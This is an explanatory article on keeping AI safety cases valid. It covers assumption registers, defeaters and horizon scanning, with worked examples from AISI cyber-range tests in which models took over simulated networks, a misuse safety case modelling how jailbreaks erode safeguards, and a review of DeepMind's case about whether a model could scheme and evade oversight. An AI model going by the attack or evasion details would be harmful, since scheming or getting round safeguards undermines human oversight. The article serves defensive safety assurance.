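# Assumption registers and horizon scanning for AI safety cases: tracking the outside-world premises of a safety argument

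## Why a safety argument depends on facts about the outside world

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and AI developers have begun to adopt the method. Part of an AI safety case concerns the model and its safeguards. Another part concerns facts about the outside world that can change even when the model doesn't, such as how capable attackers are, what help they can already get from other models, and how well their targets defend themselves.

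### The AI Security Institute's network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how well AI models can hack by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May and also completed a second range, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

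In April AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for steps that would have set off alarms in a real company. Anyone writing a safety case that spring could reasonably have included the premise that networks following good security practice would withstand an attack run by AI.

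AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has strict controls on administrators' access and, unlike the earlier ranges, no planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network and no login credentials, and their only goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that these two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12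 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours, with a fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public would get from them. Each computer ran automated protection, but no human or AI was monitoring or responding to alarms. A misconfigured router also gave the models more starting access than AISI intended, letting them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other ways the network differed from a real company's. The software lacked the latest patches, AISI had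 turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. However, AISI noted that better tooling, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved the results.

The premise that defended networks hold combines two kinds of defence that Zero Energy separates. A network can be hardened, meaning well configured and tightly controlled, and it can also have people who notice intruders and remove them. The December result is strong evidence against relying on hardening alone, at least once an attacker has some access to the inside, but it is no evidence either way about the people. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and thought that such attacks would probably be detectable.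 Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, point in a similar direction. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on evasion tasks, barely above its predecessor's 51%, and its attacks did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI attacked different systems, so their findings need not conflict, but "hardened" evidently has no fixed meaning.

A developer who wants to keep the older argument has to rewrite the premise, perhaps to claim that networks stay secure if someone monitors them around the clock and can respond within about five hours. This narrower claim is true of fewer organisations, and Zero Energy did not test it.

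### What a safety case contains

The British Ministry of Defence's standard definition of a safety case, which AISI quoted when it began its own work on safety cases in 2024, requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Because the definition includes the environment, the argument depends on facts about the outside world.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and sketches an example of each. The example objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is a hierarchy of claims which together imply that the developer has met the objective. In the sketch, the top claim is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried, and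 the claims below it name particular dangerous abilities that the model lacks. Evidence, such as test results and reports from outside experts who tried to draw out those abilities, supports the lowest claims. The scope specifies the setting in which the safety case applies, which in this example is one where anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff.

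Reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until the developer's argument shows otherwise. Critics worry that safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and check. An argument that was sound when reviewers approved it but is now out of date would also give false assurance.

A safety argument rests on three kinds of premises. Some are about the model, for example that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot take over a hardened network by itself. The developer can check these by testing the model. Others are about the developer's safeguards, for example that Astra refuses most requests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. A safety case could support this premise with OpenAI's report that Astra refused 91.5% of such requests in a set of tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The third kind, external premises, are statements about the world outside the system and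 its safeguards that the safety case needs to be true, for example that hospitals install urgent security patches before criminals exploit the flaws. The developer cannot settle this premise with laboratory tests and has little power to make it true, and nobody is obliged to tell the developer when it stops being true.

These kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking ability is to work out and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This criterion describes the model, but whether the model meets it also depends on how well defended those targets are, so the same model could drop below the threshold if the world's defences improved enough. How a fact is classified also depends on whose safety case it is. The Zero Energy result is a fact about OpenAI's own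 model, but for a rival developer it is a fact about what attackers may be able to get elsewhere.

### Four families of external premise

One group of premises concerns who the attackers are, what they want and what they can afford. An example is "criminal gangs cannot pay for weeks of expert work on a single target". A median cost of $168 casts doubt on that premise, although the figure covers only the use of the model, with its safeguards off. Attackers' costs are falling outside the laboratory too. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed this largely to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

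Another family of premises concerns what other models and tools offer those attackers. One might be "no model that anyone can download is able to break into a company network unaided". Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, matter a great deal here because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects open models to reach abilities comparable to those of the December models during 2027, based on AISI's finding that open models trail the frontier by four to six months.

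Other premises concern defences, such as the one about hospitals and patches. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior NCSC official argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. A patch also protects nobody until someone installs it, so a record number of patches is partly good news and partly more work for every organisation that runs the software.

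The last family of premises covers what rival developers and governments do. One such premise would have been that no competitor would release a model with Critical hacking ability in 2026. It became false that November, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating. A developer might also assume that a new public programme will protect likely targets. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a set of measures in October, but an announcement is only weak support for such a premise until the measures are working.

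### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

Many external premises supply the baseline for a comparison. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that an actor gains from an AI system, compared with what was available without it. Marginal risk is the risk that the system adds to what other available systems and tools already pose. Absolute risk is the system's total risk, with nothing subtracted for those alternatives.

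Suppose 200 criminal groups each try once a year to break into a hospital network. With the models and tools they already have, each group has a 5% chance of success, which makes 10 break-ins a year. A developer then releases a new model, every group uses it, and the chance rises to 6%. The uplift for each group is one percentage point. The marginal risk is 2 extra break-ins a year, and the absolute risk is 12. The table shows what can happen next while the developer's model stays the same. All the numbers, here and in the table, are invented.

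| Situation | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Uplift | Marginal risk per year | Absolute risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 2 | 12 |
| An equally useful free model appears | 6% | 6% | none | 0 | 12 |
| A rival service shuts criminals out | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 8 | 12 |
| Hospital defences weaken | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 10 | 30 |
| Attempts rise from 200 to 1,000 | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 10 | 60 |

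The second row is contested. The developer can now truthfully say that its model adds no risk, since withdrawing it would not protect any hospital. That is a fair reason to judge a developer by marginal risk. But every other developer can make the same argument by pointing to the models already available, and a series of small additions can raise absolute risk substantially without anyone releasing a model that looks dangerous by comparison. A safety case based on marginal risk also depends heavily on premises about other developers' products, which is why the argument in the third row weakens when a competitor behaves better.

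The last row is close to what the NCSC described in November 2026. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks were faster, larger in scale and more persistent, but the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Anyone measuring only new capabilities per attacker would have found little change. Estimates like those in the table are hard to get, though Clymer and colleagues have built a quantitative safety case for misuse.

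### How the argument fails while the model stays the same

The clearest cases come from tools that outsiders add. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, scored 18 models on how far they could get inside a test network. Claude Mythos scored 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. When Booz Allen then paired Sonnet 5 with added attack software, the ranking no longer held (The Next Web, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*). A safety case for Sonnet 5 based on the low score would have depended, perhaps implicitly, on nobody supplying that software. Buhl and colleagues anticipate part of this problem in their sketch, which allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software. Once actual gains exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

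Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in a November speech that attackers can now find and exploit, at great scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Those organisations may have changed nothing, but their judgement that the weaknesses were tolerable depended on how much effort an attacker would need to find them, and that effort fell. After Zero Energy, the NCSC said that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

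When an external premise fails, the safety case loses its stated reason for concluding that the model is safe, and someone has to find out whether another reason is good enough. The model may still be safe because its safeguards are strong enough by themselves, or because attackers have better tools elsewhere and no longer need it.

It can also be hard to tell that a premise has failed. On 3 November, officials had seen no rise in the exploitation of software flaws to match the surge in discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks and dated its start to September. Both statements can be correct because they are based on different counts. But a developer who checked only the first, early in November, would have recorded no change.

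Keeping a safety case true after release therefore takes a cycle of work. It starts with finding the external premises, since authors leave many of them unstated. The developer records them in an assumption register, a maintained list of each premise with its evidence and owner. Someone then has to watch the premises, using indicators where a regular measurement exists and horizon scanning, an open-ended search for new developments, where none does. For each premise, the developer sets a trigger in advance, the value or event at which a named person must start a reassessment. Scheduled reviews catch changes that no trigger covers, and their findings go back into the register. Each of these jobs needs a responsible person, who may work for the developer, a regulator or a public institute such as AISI.

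## How to find the outside-world assumptions in a safety argument

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, whose planners were trying to look 30 years ahead and could no longer do so by extending current trends. Users start from an existing plan and work out what has to be true of the world for it to succeed. The same method can be applied to a finished safety case.

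### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the work into five steps, the first of which is to identify the important assumptions. It defines an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. The assertion can be true or false, because people disagree about which of their beliefs are facts. An assumption is important if its negation would significantly change the organisation's operations or plans. For example, one Army concept assumed that American forces would fight alongside allies. This assumption was unimportant, however much the Army had spent on preparing for it, because the Army would have operated in much the same way without allies. The concept also assumed that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was important, because the concept would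 have been in serious trouble if it were false. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term "load-bearing" instead of "important".

The next step is to find which of these assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the planning time horizon (the furthest date the plan considers). Without a horizon, almost every assumption would count as vulnerable, since almost anything can change eventually.

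The last three steps prepare for an assumption's possible failure. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption's vulnerability is changing. A shaping action is a step the organisation takes now to control that vulnerability, usually to stop the assumption from failing. A hedging action is a step it takes now to prepare in case the assumption fails anyway. In Dewar's example, a person with an unreliable car has planned a dinner. Taking the car to a mechanic is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. A developer whose safety case assumes that hospitals patch their software quickly could pay for patching tools (shaping) or prepare a way to restrict its model's hacking abilities at short notice (hedging).

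Few organisations write their assumptions down. Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for statements in the plan that reflect a choice, and asking what about the world would make that choice the right one. "We will stress offensive operations" is more useful for this than "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", which is little help because no army would choose the opposite, while an army could reasonably stress defence. In a safety case, a promise to review suspicious accounts within a day reflects a choice, and implies that attackers need longer than a day to do serious damage.

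For the Army, the RAND team read the planning documents, interviewed their writers and identified 23 assumptions. Of these, 15 were explicit in the documents and 8 were implicit. In the sample that Dewar and colleagues print, only the implicit assumptions were arguably important. This may be because planners write down the assumptions they have debated, and so have already planned for.

Dewar and colleagues advise against shortening the list of assumptions early. If it grows too long, planners should at least wait until they have checked which assumptions are vulnerable, and should then delete only with the agreement of the organisation's leaders. Cold War planners looking for unlikely events to delete might well have chosen the disappearance of the Soviet threat to Europe.

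They also admit that planners cannot know when they have found every assumption. Their remedy is to repeat the exercise, so that the list becomes more complete with each planning cycle. They surveyed experts to identify possible changes in the world, but they had no systematic procedure for working out which assumptions each change would break, and relied on discussion. The evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who developed it. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, but nobody has compared the results with those of a parallel plan made by another method.

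### A misuse safety case, claim by claim

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is a good example on which to try the first two steps. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm the assistant adds does not exceed a set threshold. The argument has three main claims. The first is that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one pathway to harm. The second is that the risk along that pathway stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows certain policies. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

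A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. Together with the first claim, these definitions introduce a premise about the world, that people with more money or more skill gain nothing dangerous from the assistant. The $30,000 limit also becomes outdated when the price of equipment or expert help falls, because a person with the same budget can then do more.

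To estimate the risk, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model with four main parts:

- The existing risk is the harm to expect if nobody deploys the assistant.
- The time-cost curve gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time. There is one curve for novices without the assistant and a higher one for novices with an unprotected version of it.
- Willingness to pay is the distribution of how long novices will keep trying before they give up.
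- The safeguard evasion cost is the extra time a novice needs to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer measures it with a red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards.

In each situation, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage done by a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices persist. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards enter the calculation by stretching the time-cost curve. If a novice with the unprotected assistant would need 30 days to reach some chance of success, and evading the safeguards for the same requests takes another 60 days, the novice now needs 90 days to reach it.

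An invented example shows how much depends on the outside world. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, giving up on half after 30 days and the rest after 90. Without the assistant, a 90-day attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a 30-day attempt never does, so there are 0.1 successes a year. With an unprotected assistant, the chances rise to 10% for a 90-day attempt and 2% for a 30-day one, which makes 1.2 successes a year. If safeguards triple the time everything takes, the chances fall to 2% and zero. That leaves 0.2 successes a year, an uplift of 0.1 over having no assistant.

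Suppose someone starts selling a reliable jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards, so that evasion takes no time. The uplift rises from 0.1 to 1.1. If instead all novices become patient enough to keep going for 90 days, the uplift rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

The table covers the rest of the argument in the same way. The events in the last column are illustrations and do not come from Clymer and colleagues.

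| Where the fact enters | What has to be true of the world | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices gain dangerous help | Skilled or well-funded groups gain little | Such groups use assistants to save months of work |
| Attempts per year | The number of people trying stays steady | A publicised attack inspires imitators |
| Damage per success | Emergency services and other defences stay as good as experts assumed | Budget cuts |
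| Existing risk | Other tools help novices no more than experts assumed | A more capable open-weight model appears |
| Willingness to pay | Most novices give up when experts expect them to | Automated agents make it easy to keep going |
| Safeguard evasion cost | Novices are no better at evasion than the red team | Skilled people sell jailbreaks cheaply |
| Account bans | Getting a new account past identity checks takes a long time | Stolen identities become cheaper |
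| Safeguards stay in place | No outsider is both willing and able to remove them | Thieves steal the model's parameters |

Every row passes the test of importance if a large enough change would push the estimated risk over the threshold. How many rows are vulnerable depends on the time horizon. Clymer and colleagues forecast risk one month ahead, and their red team keeps testing throughout deployment, buying jailbreaks on black markets if necessary, so the developer would notice fairly soon if evasion became easier. Most of the other outside facts rest on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues urge developers in their conclusion to keep revisiting assumptions and threat models, but none of the developer's three policies sets a date for asking the experts again. The horizon for those premises is therefore the whole deployment, and any of them could plausibly fail over a year or two.

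The argument about account bans rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. The developer has a separate red team test how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and Clymer and colleagues say this test needs doing only once for a given set of checks. That is correct only if criminals do not find better or cheaper ways to defeat those checks.

How long a developer has to respond also depends on how people react to news of a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues allow one month to correct a deployment that has become dangerous, based on a simulation in which a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when. If the news prompted many more people to try, the developer might have much less time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that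 one month is arbitrary and that the argument does not suit harms that a person could cause within days.

They say that some of the model's assumptions are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative by erring towards overstating the risk. For most inputs this means choosing a high number, but for existing risk it means choosing a low one, because the model subtracts it. An old estimate of existing risk may still be unsafe to keep, even though better outside tools would only raise the true figure, because a novice can combine those tools with the assistant. That would raise the risk with the assistant too, possibly by more than it raises existing risk.

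This exercise is possible because Clymer and colleagues are unusually open about their inputs. Most of the outside facts appear in the model as named quantities, but the evidence is weak because for nearly all of them it consists of "expert assessment".

### The outside review of DeepMind's case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. The model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests indicated that it lacked them.

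*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of this argument by six outsiders. They each spent about a day a week on it for three months (roughly four person-months in total) and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing the case and explaining it so clearly, but found important gaps.

The safety case had no exact description of the system it covered, which could have been the language model alone or the language model together with its tools, memory and human overseers. The reviewers wrote their own description, which had 11 components, and noted that DeepMind's tests covered only one. This matters because a model's surroundings can supply what it lacks. For example, a model that cannot work out its situation might find the information in a document that an employee has given it.

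The published case also lacked a model of the environment. DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. If DeepMind assumed that its internal systems were isolated from the rest of the world, the case did not make this clear.

The argument also relied on a claim about human organisations, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with two past incidents, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had set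 the threshold at $1 billion. CrowdStrike is the better example because the estimated losses were $2 billion or more in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss falls below the threshold.

DeepMind had given only an informal period of validity, saying that the case should also hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months, and did not tie this to anything measurable. Meanwhile the company was working to improve planning and awareness of context, which make products more useful but weaken the argument that the model cannot scheme. The reviewers recommended that a safety case name the events that trigger re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a change in where the company uses the model, or new threat intelligence. They also recommended validity boundaries, which are explicit conditions under which the case ceases to hold, and proposed defining them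 by model version, deployment context and capability thresholds. These three boundaries are not enough for a misuse case, because attackers could acquire better tools elsewhere while the developer stayed within all of them.

### Searching for defeaters

The reviewers recorded many of their objections as defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. One defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". Anyone who writes this down has also found an unstated premise, that the wind higher up is much like the wind the operator has measured. Searching for defeaters helps to find external premises because it is usually easier to think of a way for a plan to go wrong than to list everything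 one takes for granted.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater. Take the claim that novices need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm, which the developer supports with a survey of experts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for example a novice who managed it in nine days. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that the experts answered before a new generation of AI agents came out. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the experts may have described a typical novice when the claim is about the fastest one. Flaws in reasoning are easy to overlook, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes logical fallacies as often subtle and implicit.

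The DeepMind reviewers followed the method in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which compares this search to the search for hazards in engineering and presents it as a way to counter confirmation bias. Under this method, a safety case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that the process also accommodate threats identified after deployment.

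Defeaters can be too vague to help. Gohar and colleagues found several in published work that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a form for recording the assumptions behind each defeater, the event that would trigger it and the conditions in which it applies. When they filled one in for a medical nanodevice made of DNA, they found assumptions about reaction speeds that the original argument depended on but did not include. But they have tried the form in only two detailed case studies, and they warn that authors can still list trivial defeaters and leave out serious ones to make a case look thorough.

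### What authors, outsiders and structured methods find

The DeepMind review allows a rough comparison of what authors and outsiders notice in the same document. The reviewers listed 20 defeaters and credited DeepMind with having already noted 10 of them. Those 10 mostly concern test quality, abilities that might let a model get round human oversight, and pressures that might weaken that oversight. At least half of the 10 that the reviewers added concern the model's surroundings, such as information that employees supply, access that they grant too freely, or software that lets the model carry out long chains of actions. DeepMind had thought hard about possible flaws in its argument but had paid less attention to the setting its staff saw every day.

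Authors also tend to mention that assumptions exist without listing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 50% on this point because its framework acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not spell them out. The assessors' examples of what it should have included were all about the model, its monitor and the people testing them, not the outside world. Similarly, none of the 20 defeaters in the DeepMind review concerns outside attackers, other developers' models or society's defences. This is partly because the case was about a model misbehaving inside a company, but it still suggests that a general request to find assumptions will mostly produce internal ones, and that someone should ask specifically about the outside world.

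Dewar and colleagues say that knowledge of the organisation is crucial for finding the assumptions in its plans, while outsiders may be better at imagining what could change. Outsiders can also help find missing assumptions once a list exists. Dewar suggests showing them the list with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to add any that seem obvious to them. However, the DeepMind reviewers, who were outsiders, often could not tell whether a document was missing or merely unpublished, and they spent time reconstructing things that the company may already have had.

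A structured method makes people look in places they would otherwise skip, but it does not find everything. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019) reports a small experiment in which six participants used written guidelines to look for flaws in a software design. On average, they found about half of the 48 flaws and reported only about two false ones. Safety cases may be different, but when a checklist produces few false alarms, people can easily assume that it also missed little.

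The DeepMind reviewers similarly anticipated many of their structured review's findings when they first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. The more experienced readers found more. The notes also included a few significant points that the structured review never developed, such as that stealth is unnecessary if nobody is monitoring the model effectively. The reviewers had just studied the method, so this was not a clean test of unaided judgement. Still, separate first readings take little effort, and the notes are worth keeping.

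In a follow-up paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) adapted DeepMind's argument for an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They added two checks that test outside-world assumptions more directly. The first is to list the argument's simplifications and ask whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. For example, the misuse case assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, which may be true enough for a month but not for two years. The second is to compare the argument with independent sources and explain any disagreement. They judged these checks the most valuable additions to current practice, though they had tried them only on this scenario and one much more speculative argument.

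AI models can also generate many defeaters, so the work shifts from thinking of objections to sorting them. In the data behind *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), human reviewers assessed 171 defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. They scored each component of a defeater 0 if it was absent or did not follow the required form, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. The same scale would suit a list of external premises, where "attackers may improve" would score 1 and "a jailbreak goes on sale for less than $30,000" would score 2.

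Outside review is slow compared with how long a safety case stays valid. One round of review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, and DeepMind had expected the case to hold for about four. The review came out in April 2026, 11 months after the original paper. A developer that waits for outsiders to point out its external premises may therefore learn of them after the safety case has expired. It needs to list them itself before release, even if the list is incomplete, and give reviewers the list along with the argument.

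## What an assumption register records and how it is used

The simplest assumption register is a spreadsheet. Someone who did not write the safety case should be able to look up a premise, see which conclusions depend on it and find out who has to act. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) treat any claim asserted without justification as an assumption. The register should include these claims. It should also include external premises with good evidence behind them, because that evidence goes out of date.

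### The Ministry of Defence's assumptions lists

The British Ministry of Defence (MoD) already uses lists of this kind. Its guidance on equipment safety, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), notes that an early safety case is likely to rest on several assumptions, because direct evidence such as trial results does not exist yet. It says that if evidence cannot replace an assumption, people who know the subject should review and agree it. It also suggests putting assumptions in a separate document, the Master Data and Assumptions List, so that this review can happen well before anyone writes the safety case report.

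The MoD's *Master Data Assumption List* (2016) is a real example from a contract for safety and environmental support. Its columns include the assumption, its source and owner, the dates it was added and reviewed, what it affects, the ministry's confidence in it and how much an error would matter. It has no columns for what would make an assumption false, what to measure or what to do after a failure, so nothing in the list prompts anyone to check an assumption again.

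The form that Gohar and colleagues designed for recording defeaters covers some of what is missing. They surveyed 46 publications and drew up 16 criteria, which include monitoring arrangements and the events that should prompt a re-evaluation. Several other criteria cover an objection's history, such as who raised it, what expertise they had and how others answered it. Gohar and colleagues want to keep rejected objections because these can be as informative as accepted ones, and because staff who remember the reasoning eventually leave.

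### Three worked entries

Suppose a developer offers a hosted model, meaning that people can use it only through the developer's servers. Its safety case concludes that the model adds little to the risk of a biological attack, and supports this with three claims:

- Claim A: people who want help with an attack rarely get it past the safeguards.
- Claim B: the help that does get through is not enough for a workable plan, even in combination with other tools.
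- Claim C: people who have a plan cannot buy the DNA they need.

The table gives three entries from the developer's register as of December 2026. All the details are invented.

| Field | Attackers' means | Other models | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Anyone who tries to use the model for a biological attack has less than $50,000 and no laboratory training | No model that people can run without safeguards gives an untrained person as much dangerous help as this one would without its safeguards | DNA suppliers stop at least 95% of orders for dangerous sequences from buyers they cannot verify |
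| Claims it supports | A, B and C | B | C |
| Evidence and date | Interviews with 12 police and intelligence specialists, March 2026 | Biology test, October 2026: the best such model scored 41, this one 63 | Test orders, November 2026: suppliers stopped 97 of 100 |
| Confidence that it will hold for a year | 85% | 40% | 70% |
| What would make it false | A trained scientist joins a violent group | Someone releases a stronger open-weight model | A new supplier skips the checks |
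| Indicator | Skills and funds of suspects in known plots | Score of each major new model on the same test, within two weeks of release | Share of test orders stopped each quarter, overall and by supplier |
| Trigger | One confirmed case outside the limits | A score of 55 | Fewer than 95 stopped, or one supplier fills every order |
| Response | Repeat the safeguard tests with more money and a trained biologist | Test what people can do with both models together | Alert the supplier and stop relying on claim C until a retest |
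| Owner | Head of threat intelligence | Head of model testing | Head of biosecurity |
| Review date | March 2027 | January 2027 | February 2027 |
| History | March 2026: raised the limit from $30,000 after a specialist objected | October 2026: lowered the trigger from 60 because the combined test takes six weeks | November 2026: replaced suppliers' own statements with test orders |

The wording matters most, because the rest of the entry depends on it. A single arrest could disprove the version in the table, but almost no news could disprove a claim as vague as "Attackers are unskilled". Even the version in the table cannot be fully confirmed, because it covers everyone who might attempt an attack. The interviews show only that 12 specialists did not know of a counterexample in March.

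An owner who states confidence as a number has to be specific about how good the evidence is. For example, 97 stopped orders out of 100 is weaker support for a 95% rate than it appears. If suppliers really stopped exactly 95% of orders, a test of this size would still produce 97 or more about a quarter of the time. The true rate could therefore be somewhat below the 95% the premise needs.

The owner should be a named person with a deputy, although the table gives only job titles. Someone also has to look after the register as a whole. ASEMS gives custody of the entire safety case to the project member with formal responsibility for safety, who retains custody even when a contractor writes the safety case.

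The review date limits how long an entry can stand without anyone checking it. In the imaginary robotics company that Barrett and colleagues describe, the safety case's top claim covers three months. If the company replaces a component sooner, such as the underlying Gemini model, the coding agent loses permission to merge code until someone revalidates the case. Changes in the outside world often come without such an obvious event, so catching them depends more on the review date.

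### From a failed premise to the conclusions it supports

When a premise fails, people can use the row of supported claims to see where to look. The standard method comes from Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. Kelly and McDermid, who worked with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, found that many safety cases left assumptions implicit, so working out the effect of a change required "a significant amount of detective work". Their method needs a safety argument drawn as a tree, with explicit links from each claim to its supporting claims, evidence and context. Context includes assumptions, and so most external premises.

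In what Kelly and McDermid call the damage phase, engineers trace a change through the tree. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims it supports. Doubt about context also spreads downwards, because each claim inherits the context of the claim above it. In the example, the premise about attackers' means is part of the top claim's context, so if it fails, all three supporting claims are in question.

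This tracing finds only potential damage, so an engineer must decide which of it is real. Suppose police arrest a plotter who has $80,000 but no laboratory training. Claim A is undermined because the developer tested the safeguards against people with only $50,000. Claim C is also in doubt if a richer buyer could set up a convincing front company. Claim B may be unaffected if its evidence comes from untrained volunteers who had access to every commercial tool. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for "no-impact" decisions like this one, since a mistaken one can hide the full effect of a change.

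In the recovery phase, engineers start from the highest damaged claim and repair the argument downwards. They can weaken the claim, restrict the context or find new evidence. The developer in the example could accept a higher estimate of the risk, limit biology help to verified laboratories, or repeat the safeguard tests with a larger budget. A repair can damage other parts of the argument, so the engineers have to trace its effects too. For instance, limiting access would change who uses the model and could make evidence from ordinary accounts irrelevant.

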